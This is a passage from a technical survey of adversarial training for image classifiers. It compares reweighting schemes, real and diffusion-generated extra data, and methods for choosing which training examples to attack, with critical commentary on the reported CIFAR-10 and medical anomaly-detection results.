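| LRAT | TRADES | WRN-32-10 | 52.14% | 52.17% |

Only MAIL with TRADES on ResNet-18 shows a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the Wide ResNet the gain is half a point, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.22. In both cases accuracy on unaltered images fell by more than two points. TRADES has a setting that exchanges this accuracy for robustness, so some of the gain may come from a different balance between the two. A fair test would first adjust plain TRADES to match MAIL's accuracy on unaltered images.

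LRAT gains nothing under AutoAttack, although it trains on two attacks for every image. Gao and colleagues concede that its improvement on this test is minor and recommend training on several different attacks. On SVHN it scored 47.65%, compared with 47.84% for standard training, so its gains under the weaker PGD and CW attacks didn't carry over there either.

Very uneven weights may be harmful whichever images they favour. Loss scaling in MLCAT gives more influence to images with small losses, nearly the opposite of GAIRAT, but like GAIRAT it did very well under PGD-20 and badly under AutoAttack. When a few images dominate the loss, training can neglect the margins of the others.

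Kanai and colleagues keep the focus on vulnerable images but drop the weights. Their method, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), uses ordinary cross-entropy for images with large margins and a different loss for those with small ones:

$$\ell = -z_y + \sum_k \log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big),$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $z_y$ that of the correct class. This loss judges each class separately, so it pushes the correct score up and every wrong score down, even when the correct class is already ahead. It is never smaller than cross-entropy, and for random scores with ten classes it was about four times as large.

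They prove that the new loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, however heavily cross-entropy is weighted. This is because the margin under cross-entropy grows only with the logarithm of the product of weight and training time. With ten classes and a product of 10,000, their formulas give a margin of 11.5 for cross-entropy. Multiplying its weight by ten raises this to only 13.8, while the new loss reaches 18.4 at the original weight. The proof treats the scores of one image as numbers that training can move freely. In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so raising one image's margin may lower another's.

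In the reported experiments, SOVR raised the margins of difficult images without lowering those of easy ones. It was more robust under AutoAttack than standard training, GAIRAT and MAIL, and worked best when combined with TRADES. It also improved results when added to training with a million synthetic images.

Giving vulnerable images special treatment can therefore coincide with higher accuracy under AutoAttack, provided that training doesn't neglect the rest. DyART also fits this pattern, since it penalises closeness to the decision boundary but still trains on unaltered images. SOVR and DyART both change the loss as well as which images they emphasise, so the new loss might help just as much on other images. SOVR's choice of images matters only if SOVR also beats a version that switches the loss for the same number of randomly chosen images.

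## Adding real and generated data

Blending and reweighting reuse the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding new images has improved robustness far more. The best networks trained without extra data reached 57% to 60% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best one trained on hundreds of millions of generated images reached almost 74%.

### Why robustness can take more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many examples a robust classifier needs in a simple artificial problem. Each example is a list of $d$ values. The average example of one class has values typically about 1 in size, and the average of the other class is the same list with every sign reversed. Each example is its class average plus random noise in every value, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

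At this noise level, one labelled example is usually enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. The number $n$ needed for low robust error satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower bound, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better under attack than always giving the same answer. Apart from the logarithm, the requirement grows with the square of the perturbation limit and the square root of the number of input values. Going from 32-by-32 colour images to 224-by-224 ones multiplies the input values by 49, and so the examples needed by about 7.

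A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of $n$ training examples, with the signs reversed for one class. Each weight is then its true value, about 1 in size, plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The errors from this noise mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but they add up under attack. The difference between the classes contributes about $d$ to the score, and the attack can remove about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ by exploiting the noise. The classifier therefore becomes robust once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

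How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every input value is either −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to −1 or 1 does not. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

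The theorem proves that robustness can require more data, but it doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 has too little. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is more direct evidence of a shortage. A Wide ResNet's attackable share of training examples fell close to zero, but the network classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack.

### Why fresh images keep the share up

If a network sees every training image only once, the attack always runs on images that the network hasn't trained on yet. The fraction it flips in each batch therefore estimates the robust error on new images from the same source. If the attack fools the network on 30% of new images, about 30% of each batch is attackable, and that share can't fall much below 30% until the network becomes more robust on new images.

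This follows from the definition of the share, so it isn't evidence that a high share improves robustness. The share stays high because the network has had no chance to memorise the images, and any gain in robustness may come from avoiding memorisation.

Actual training runs usually repeat some images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a network for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. If each epoch had the usual 50,000 images, training used 100 million images, counting repeats, so each generated image was used at most about twice on average. With only the original photographs, each would have been used 2,000 times.

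### Unlabelled photographs

Labelling new photographs is expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that most of the extra examples don't need human labels. They proved that, in Schmidt and colleagues' first artificial problem, a learner needs only as many labels for robustness as for ordinary accuracy, if it has enough unlabelled examples. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, then uses its predictions as labels for the rest.

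Irrelevant examples make this much less efficient. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to one of the two classes, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, so it needs four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and labelled them with an ordinary network. They then trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES on these images and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its accuracy was 62.5% under their strongest PGD attack and 89.7% on unaltered images, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for a published TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same images left accuracy under attack at 0%, so extra data helps only when combined with adversarial training.

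SVHN's 531,000 extra images come with true labels, so researchers could measure how much robust accuracy drops when a model predicts the labels instead. Robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with predicted labels and 86.4% with true labels.

On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points. It also warns that a larger selection from the same collection contains more images outside the CIFAR-10 classes.

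Extra photographs also seem to prevent most robust overfitting. The clearest evidence comes from *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025), which repeated this kind of training and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Without extra images, robust accuracy on the test set peaked at about epoch 75. With all 500,000 extra images, it peaked at about epoch 185, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 57.6% at epoch 100 to 58.6% at epoch 200. In Rice and colleagues' main run, by contrast, robust test error rose by 8.2 points after the first learning-rate cut.

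### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates new ones by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added a million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Images from DDPM, a diffusion model, raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points, compared with 1.55 for BigGAN and 1.07 for VDVAE, two other kinds of generator. Each generator supplied the same number of images, so volume alone can't explain the gains.

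*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) then reached 66.10% with DDPM images and no outside photographs, slightly more than the best earlier network had reached with such photographs. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images. The generator had learned only from the original training set. One plausible reason it still helped is that it can produce endless variations that look like real photographs, which are much harder to memorise than 50,000 fixed images.

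*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) combined 300 million images from three generators. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at a limit of 8/255. The networks and training methods differ, so the images don't account for every gain. Some rows also include another strong attack besides AutoAttack.

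| Images added | Robust accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* |
| None, but with CutMix | 60.07% | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* |
| Real photographs | 65.87% | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* |
| DDPM images | 66.10% | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* |
| 50 million EDM images | 70.69% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* |
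| 300 million images from three generators | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

The last result was a record in 2024 and may still have been one in 2025, when Ghosh and colleagues wrote that the best method on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, used a few hundred million generated images.

In that record run, one in eight images was an original CIFAR-10 photograph. The network processed 500 million images in all, so it trained on each photograph about 1,250 times but on most generated images only once or twice. The attackable share may therefore have been far lower among the photographs than among the generated images, and a combined figure would hide the difference. If so, the network set the record despite the heavy repetition of the photographs.

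### How far more data can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further this approach could go. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million images, showing each image about once. They used seven sets of generated images of different quality and fitted the test loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and it falls as the generated images improve.

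Putting their fitted values for the best generator into this formula gives a sense of the diminishing returns. Going from 100 million images to a billion would add about 3.4 points of robust accuracy, and going from one billion to ten billion would add only about 2. Even with unlimited images and parameters, accuracy would level off at about 84%. With a perfect generator, it would level off at about 90%. (These are accuracies under a PGD attack that usually gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.)

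Such extrapolations go far beyond the tested sizes, but the formula did help choose better training settings. It implied that the 70.69% network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% by training on more images. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any original photographs.

Lower-quality generated images stopped helping sooner, probably because the network was learning features that real photographs don't share. Memorising individual images can't be the main reason, since the network saw each one only about once.

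### Volume or closeness to the decision boundary

Adding SVHN's extra images raised robust accuracy by more than ten points, although Carmon and colleagues describe them as easier than the main training set. The extra CIFAR-10 photographs were also far from borderline, because the people who collected them chose the ones that a classifier scored most highly for each class. This is unexpected if a shortage of attackable examples is the problem, because images near the decision boundary should then help the most.

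Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a small set of borderline images could replace a large general one. Their best method works in four steps:

1. It trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label the extra ones.
2. It takes each extra image's representation in the network's second-to-last layer and groups the representations into clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre.
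3. It measures the distance from each image to its two nearest centres and selects the images for which these distances are most alike.
4. It adds a random selection of other images and trains a new network on the result with TRADES.

For example, if an image's distances to its two nearest centres are 5.0 and 5.2, they differ by only 0.2, so the image probably lies between two classes. An image at distances of 2.0 and 6.0 is well inside one cluster. The method doesn't attack the images to see which ones flip, because that would take too much computation.

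The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two sources of extra images. Low-confidence selection is a simpler method that picks the images the ordinary network classifies with the least confidence, plus some random ones.

| Extra images used | 500,000 photographs | 1 million DDPM images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 20%, low confidence | 54.5% | 55.0% |
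| 20%, clustering | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| All, stopped at epoch 100 | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| All, full training | 58.6% | 58.4% |

Adding more images helps even when the amount of training is the same. By epoch 100, the networks trained on all the extra images had processed as many images as those trained on a random 20%, but the larger set gave 3.4 more points with photographs and 1.7 more with generated images. Careful selection can make up for a smaller set, since photographs selected by clustering did as well as the full set of photographs over the same number of epochs.

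It is less clear that closeness to the boundary explains why clustering works. Low-confidence selection also targets borderline images, yet it barely beat random selection on the photographs. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because it picks too many noisy outliers. Their experiments also don't establish whether the clustered images stay attackable longer during adversarial training, as they would have to for the shortage explanation to hold.

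The best selections were only partly made up of borderline images. With 20% of the generated images, accuracy was highest when 40% of the selection was borderline and 60% random. On SVHN, with 10% of the extra photographs, the best proportion of borderline images was 60%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting when too many images lie near the boundary.

Training on the selected data took 14.8 hours instead of 28.5 with photographs, and 15.3 hours instead of 57.1 with generated images. Every epoch had 50,000 images, so these runs were shorter because they had fewer epochs. Training on all the photographs for 100 epochs would take about as long as training on the selected ones, and the resulting model was only 0.2 points less robust.

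Whether a small selection is nearly as good as the full set also depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a gradual schedule and full training, the full sets reached 59.8% and 59.9%, 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than clustering. On SVHN, a tenth of the extra photographs did almost as well as all of them (75.2% compared with 75.3%).

Selecting from generated images is wasteful, because somebody first has to generate all the ones that the method discards. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also adapted a diffusion model to produce borderline images directly. They continued training DDPM with the loss

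$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DDPM}} + \lambda\,(d_2 - d_1),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from a partly denoised image to its nearest and second-nearest cluster centres, averaged over many images. The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second pushes them towards places where the two distances are equal. Only some of the final set comes from the adapted generator, and the rest comes from the original one.

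With 200,000 images made in this way, AutoAttack accuracy was 57.4%, about the same as with 200,000 images selected from a million. The whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for generating and selecting, and 61.0 hours for generating and training on the full million. Ten to twenty epochs of adaptation usually worked best. With more, the images became harder to recognise and less varied, and robustness fell.

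Another experiment used clustering to select chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images and up to 5,910 extra ones. Robust accuracy was 56% with a tenth of the extra images selected by clustering, 53% with a tenth selected at random and 58% with all of them. The test set had only about 170 images, so the three-point advantage over random selection amounts to about five X-rays.

### Ordinary augmentation

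Altering existing photographs takes far fewer resources than generating new ones, and the altered photographs can also be harder to fit. The results depend heavily on the method. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Both clearly improved ordinary accuracy but added essentially nothing to robustness.

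Rebuffi and colleagues' blending experiments showed that CutMix did better. Augmentation has helped less than generated images, possibly because an augmented photograph still contains much of the original's detail.

### Images that no longer show their class

A perturbation of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of their research group and GPT-4 classified the images and rated their confidence. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

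In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. One altered photograph of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognise.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they also got every image right that the network did, their accuracy on all 10,000 altered test images would be 90.46%. This is close to the 90% limit from the scaling formula, though the agreement could be partly luck. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

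Three people from one research group are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The participants' accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack caused many of their mistakes but not all.

Training attacks can produce invalid images too. After PGD-10, the same horse looked to people like a dog, a horse, or something in between. This is only one example, but it fits the evidence that perturbations can make training labels wrong.

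An attackable share of zero is therefore the wrong target, since some attacked images no longer match their original labels. If training attacks changed images this much as often as AutoAttack did on the test set, about 3,600 of the 50,000 training images would be mislabeled. PGD-10 is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true number may be lower. The number probably rises during training, because attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

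## Choosing which training examples to attack, and how hard

Running every attack to full strength is slow, and it can produce images that no longer show their class. With PGD-10, the attack accounts for ten of the eleven gradients that training computes for each image. Researchers have tried to reduce this computation by stopping attacks early or by leaving some images unaltered. Both methods can also preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

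### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which ends each attack soon after the prediction flips. Standard PGD-10 takes all ten steps even if the first one flips the prediction. The later steps can move the altered image so far that its representation in the network falls among those of the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mixing makes the training images very hard to fit.

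They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. The classes were separate for unaltered images, overlapped heavily after PGD-20, and overlapped much less when each attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

The algorithm checks the prediction before each step. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes τ more steps and stops if the prediction is still wrong. With τ = 1, an image that flips after three steps gets four steps, and a guarded image gets all ten. With τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets no attack.

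A theorem supports using milder attacks. If the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, the loss under the mildest successful attack is still an upper bound on the robust error, and a tighter one than the loss under the worst attack. However, a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a more robust network.

The cost of this method follows the attackable share. With τ = 0 and at most $K$ steps, the average number of attack gradients per image is

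$$C = K(1-A) + \bar{s}A,$$

where $A$ is the share of images that flip at any point during the attack and $\bar{s}$ is the average number of steps those images need. If 60% of the images flip after three steps on average, PGD-10 costs 5.8 gradients per image instead of ten. If the share falls to 40% and the average rises to four steps, the cost is 7.6. The savings therefore shrink as training turns attackable images into guarded ones.

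Zhang and colleagues recorded this count for three networks over 100 epochs. It rose gradually, with slight jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. The jumps fit the drop in the attackable share that Chen and colleagues saw after a cut. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cuts made the networks substantially more robust, but their counts come from training images, so they can't show robust overfitting.

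Accuracy on unaltered images fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy stopped improving once τ reached about 2. The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results on Wide ResNets.

| Method | Training limit | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
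| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

Friendly training improves accuracy on unaltered images by about two points at the usual limit and seems to lose little or no robustness. On a ResNet-18, it also still worked at limits above about 15/255, where standard training more or less failed.

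However, the figures for standard training come from earlier papers, and PGD-20 overstates the robustness of friendly training, which fell about five points behind standard training under the more thorough PGD+. Some of friendly training's accuracy on unaltered images therefore probably does come from giving up robustness.

### Attacking a fixed part of the training set

Friendly training still attacks nearly every image. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, instead split the training set before training began. They attacked only the images in one part, so the network saw the rest only in unaltered form.

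They first split CIFAR-10 by class and attacked only one of the ten classes. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, and attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to 0%. Similarity between classes didn't explain the differences, since robust accuracy on trucks was 56% when they attacked only birds and 35% when they attacked only cars.

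These results are from AutoAttack, with a limit of 0.5 on the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Losch and colleagues report similar results for the usual limit, which applies to the change in each value.

They then split the data by individual image. They ranked images by the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

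averaged over the epochs of its training. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes, so high-entropy images count as hard. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 varied ImageNet classes), attacking half of the images recovered most of the robust accuracy of attacking them all.

Losch and colleagues found that attacking the easiest images first gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the hardest first, but a random selection did about as well as the hardest. When they selected whole classes, the hardest classes beat a random selection on CIFAR-10, but this advantage shrank on more complex datasets and vanished on ImageNet-200. They suggest that the diversity of the attacked images matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary.

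Attacking a random half of the images roughly halves the number of successful attacks in training, yet robustness barely falls. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness depends on the number of attackable examples. However, the networks were trained with early stopping, so the results don't show whether more attackable examples would prevent the decline in robustness later in training.

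They also seem to conflict with the BulletTrain experiment on MNIST, in which the network lost most of its robustness when the attack skipped the boundary examples. A likely explanation is that a random half still contains many images that the attack can flip, whereas the BulletTrain experiment skipped nearly all the correctly classified images that an attack could flip at each point in training. A network may therefore need some successful attacks, but not all of them.

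Even fewer attacks can be enough if the network will later be retrained for another task. Losch and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, froze everything except the final classifier, and retrained that classifier on a different dataset. Attacking 30% of the original training images made the networks nearly as robust on the new task as attacking all of them.

This worked only when the attacked images had extra weight. With ten of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes under attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% when every image had equal weight, and 30% when the attacked and unattacked parts had equal total weight. On a dataset of flower photographs, choosing images at random consistently beat choosing them by entropy.

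A simple count gives the possible savings. If training attacks a fraction $\rho$ of the images with $K$ steps each, it computes

$$\frac{1+\rho K}{1+K}$$

as many gradients as full adversarial training. For half the images and the seven-step attack in this study, that is 56%. Ranking by entropy also requires an ordinary training run beforehand, which random selection avoids.

### Selecting by margin or gradient

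Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose new images to attack in every batch. Their main method works as follows:

1. It computes each unaltered image's score margin $m$, which is negative if the network is wrong.
2. It gives the image a weight of $1/|m|$, with a small constant added to $|m|$ to avoid division by zero.
3. It draws a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
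4. It attacks only those images with PGD-10 and trains on them, and adds a loss on the whole unaltered batch.

For the first two epochs, the method selects images uniformly at random because the margins aren't yet reliable.

For example, images with margins of 0.5, 2 and −4 get weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.25, so the chances of drawing each one first are 73%, 18% and 9%. The third image has the lowest chance even though the network already misclassifies it. The method therefore favours images near the boundary on either side and is unlikely to attack an image that the network gets badly wrong.

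A second version measures the similarity in direction between each image's gradient and the batch's average gradient, sets negative values to zero, and selects images in proportion to the result. The aim is to attack the images that contribute most to the current direction of training.

| Method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
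| All images attacked | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Random quarter | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 98.26% | 90.77% | 73.48% | 32.19% |

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, selecting examples by margin beats even full adversarial training, but there are reasons to doubt this result. They say they test with AutoAttack but report results only for PGD-40. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps 11.55% accuracy under attack, although such networks normally fall to about 0%, which suggests that the test attack was weak. Their full adversarial training baseline is also weak, since Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 51.05% under PGD-20.

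The time saving was also smaller than the nearly twofold reduction the paper claims. The CIFAR-10 run took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, which is 22% less, even though attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps should take about a third of the gradient computations.

### Selecting by sensitivity to augmentation

Even an image with a large margin may be easy to flip if the network's scores change steeply around it. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a margin can be as large as you like while the scores nearby change as steeply as you like. They therefore look for images whose scores change a lot when the image changes. Their method, AGAT, has four steps:

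1. It makes a randomly altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image, using flips, shifted crops, changes of shape and erased patches.
2. It runs both versions through the network and computes the stability score below.
3. It attacks the 20% or 30% of the batch with the highest scores.
4. It trains on those attacked images and on the rest unaltered.

The score is

$$s = \frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2+\eta},$$

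where $f$ gives the class scores and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two copies both differ from their originals by 10 units, and the class scores change by 2 for one image and 4 for the other, the scores are 0.2 and 0.4. AGAT would attack the second image first.

Asante and colleagues prove that this score never exceeds the steepest rate of change in a neighbourhood around the image, assuming that the copy lies within that neighbourhood. Flipping a photograph can change its pixels by far more than 8/255, so the theorem is of little use for the small box that PGD searches. They analyse the score's spread and the mix of classes it selects, but not how often PGD changes the model's prediction on the selected images.

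They trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 variant on the other datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet-200, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table gives robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | All attacked | Random 20% | Margin, 20% | AGAT, 20% | AGAT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% | 93.74% |
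| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% | 37.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-200 | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% | 13.70% |

The lead over random selection is the best evidence for the score, because both methods attack the same number of images. The lead over full adversarial training is less convincing. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached only 83.46% accuracy on unaltered images, when about 95% is typical, so the runs were probably too short for any method to reach its best results. Gradient masking also remains possible, because there are no AutoAttack results.

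At 20%, AGAT shortened training by 14% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny-ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-100 figure is odd because the two CIFAR datasets have the same number of images, all the same size, and AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. Full adversarial training took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 but 36.63 on CIFAR-100, so something else about those runs must have differed.

Ye and colleagues found margin selection ten points better than random selection on CIFAR-10, but Asante and colleagues later found no difference. In the later experiments, margin selection also took about 100 minutes, five times as long as full adversarial training, even though computing margins needs only one extra prediction per image. Asante and colleagues' version of margin selection may therefore differ from the original in ways that also affect its accuracy.

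### Stronger training on easy images

Other work recommends nearly the opposite of attacking the most vulnerable images. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, rank images by robustness confidence, a running average of the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack:

$$c_t = \alpha\,c_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,p_t.$$

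They call images with low confidence accuracy-crucial and images with high confidence robustness-crucial. For much of training, most of the first group are presumably attackable and most of the second guarded, so it is convenient to call the first group "hard" and the second "easy".

They used TRADES to test the hardest 30% of images and the easiest 30%. After the first learning-rate cut, they changed the weight of either the accuracy term or the stability term for one of the two groups.

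Reducing the weight of the stability term on hard images raised ordinary accuracy with relatively little loss of robustness. On easy images, increasing the weight from 6 to 18 made the model more robust and reduced ordinary accuracy relatively little. Putting more weight on the accuracy of hard images improved ordinary accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting.

Ge and colleagues therefore give each image a stability weight that rises evenly from the hardest image to the easiest. If the weights run from 1 to 15, an image in the middle of the ranking gets 8. This weighting improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and PGD-20 accuracy for TRADES, and raising the top weight from 10 to 20 reduced robust overfitting. In contrast, GAIRAT gives the easiest images almost no weight.

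They also used the ranking in one-step training to set the size of the attack step, with the easiest images getting the longest steps. GradAlign, the second method in the table, penalises gradients that change direction within the permitted box. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Dataset and method | Unaltered, same step for all | Unaltered, ranked steps | AutoAttack, same step for all | AutoAttack, ranked steps |
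|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FastAT | 76.13% | 89.22% | 38.94% | 37.27% |
| CIFAR-10, GradAlign | 75.96% | 76.50% | 38.41% | 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100, FastAT | 48.47% | 61.29% | 16.93% | 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100, GradAlign | 48.65% | 49.78% | 17.03% | 17.38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FastAT | 34.72% | 61.03% | 9.64% | 11.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign | 35.54% | 53.36% | 11.28% | 12.61% |

FastAT with one step size overfit catastrophically, so its figures come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. With ranked steps, it didn't collapse in 100 epochs. Shorter steps on the hard images may explain part of this, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shortening every step also helped.

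### Less vulnerable texts and patients

*Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023) also recommends making better use of robust examples, in this case for text classifiers. The researchers separated training texts by how sensitive the model was to changes in them during training. Both robust and non-robust texts mattered for test performance, but they had opposite effects on robustness. In ordinary training, the model quickly overfitted the robust texts by relying on their simple patterns before it had fully learned their robust features. The researchers designed a training method to counter this.

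Two medical studies favour less vulnerable data for a different purpose. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. An attacker raises glucose sensor readings so that the system recommends too much insulin. A separate anomaly detector checks each reading before it reaches the prediction model.

They simulated the attack on 12 patients and scored the harm at each moment by squaring the change in predicted glucose and multiplying the result by a severity factor. Moving a prediction from 90 mg/dL (normal) to 210 mg/dL (high) scores $120^2 \times 32 = 460{,}800$. They then grouped the patients by how these scores varied over time, which put three in a less vulnerable group and nine in a more vulnerable one.

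Training only on data from the three less vulnerable patients raised recall, the fraction of attacked readings caught, by 27.5% for one type of detector and 16.8% for another. A third type caught every attack with either training set. Two of the three patients had the highest proportions of normal readings, so a falsely high reading stood out more in their data.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) extended this to two hospital datasets and added attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients to the detector's training data. Compared with training on normal readings from all patients, average recall rose by 16.2% when the attacker had limited knowledge of the prediction model and by 3.93% when the attacker had full knowledge. Training time fell by 88.3%, not counting the time initially spent simulating attacks and grouping patients.

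Detectors trained on more vulnerable patients or on random groups had lower recall, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the gain. In all these tests, the attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to evade it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies train different models and test them in different ways:

| Study | What it trains | Examples it favours | Test | Main comparison |
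|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues | image classifier | hard or random images | AutoAttack | attacking all images |
| Ye and colleagues | image classifier | images with small margins | PGD-40 | attacking all images or a random quarter |
| Asante and colleagues | image classifier | images sensitive to augmentation | PGD-50 | attacking all images or a random selection |
| Ge and colleagues | image classifier | easy images | PGD and AutoAttack | one setting for all images |
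| Elnawawy and colleagues, 2025 | anomaly detector | less vulnerable patients | recall under one attack | training on all patients |
| Elnawawy and colleagues, 2026 | anomaly detector | less vulnerable patients | recall under several attacks | training on all, random or more vulnerable patients |

The medical and image results are compatible. An anomaly detector has to learn the range of normal readings, and varied patients widen that range, which makes attacks harder to spot. A classifier has to put varied images of a class on the correct side of its boundary, so dropping the unusual ones removes information it needs. The medical studies also leave the prediction model unchanged.

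The image studies differ in whether they attack the remaining images. Losch and colleagues found easy images a poor choice when the others weren't attacked. Ge and colleagues attack every image and change only how much each one counts, so their network still learns from attacks on hard images. Both results can hold if a network needs attacks on varied images and then benefits from extra training on the easy ones. This is an inference, since neither paper tests the combination.

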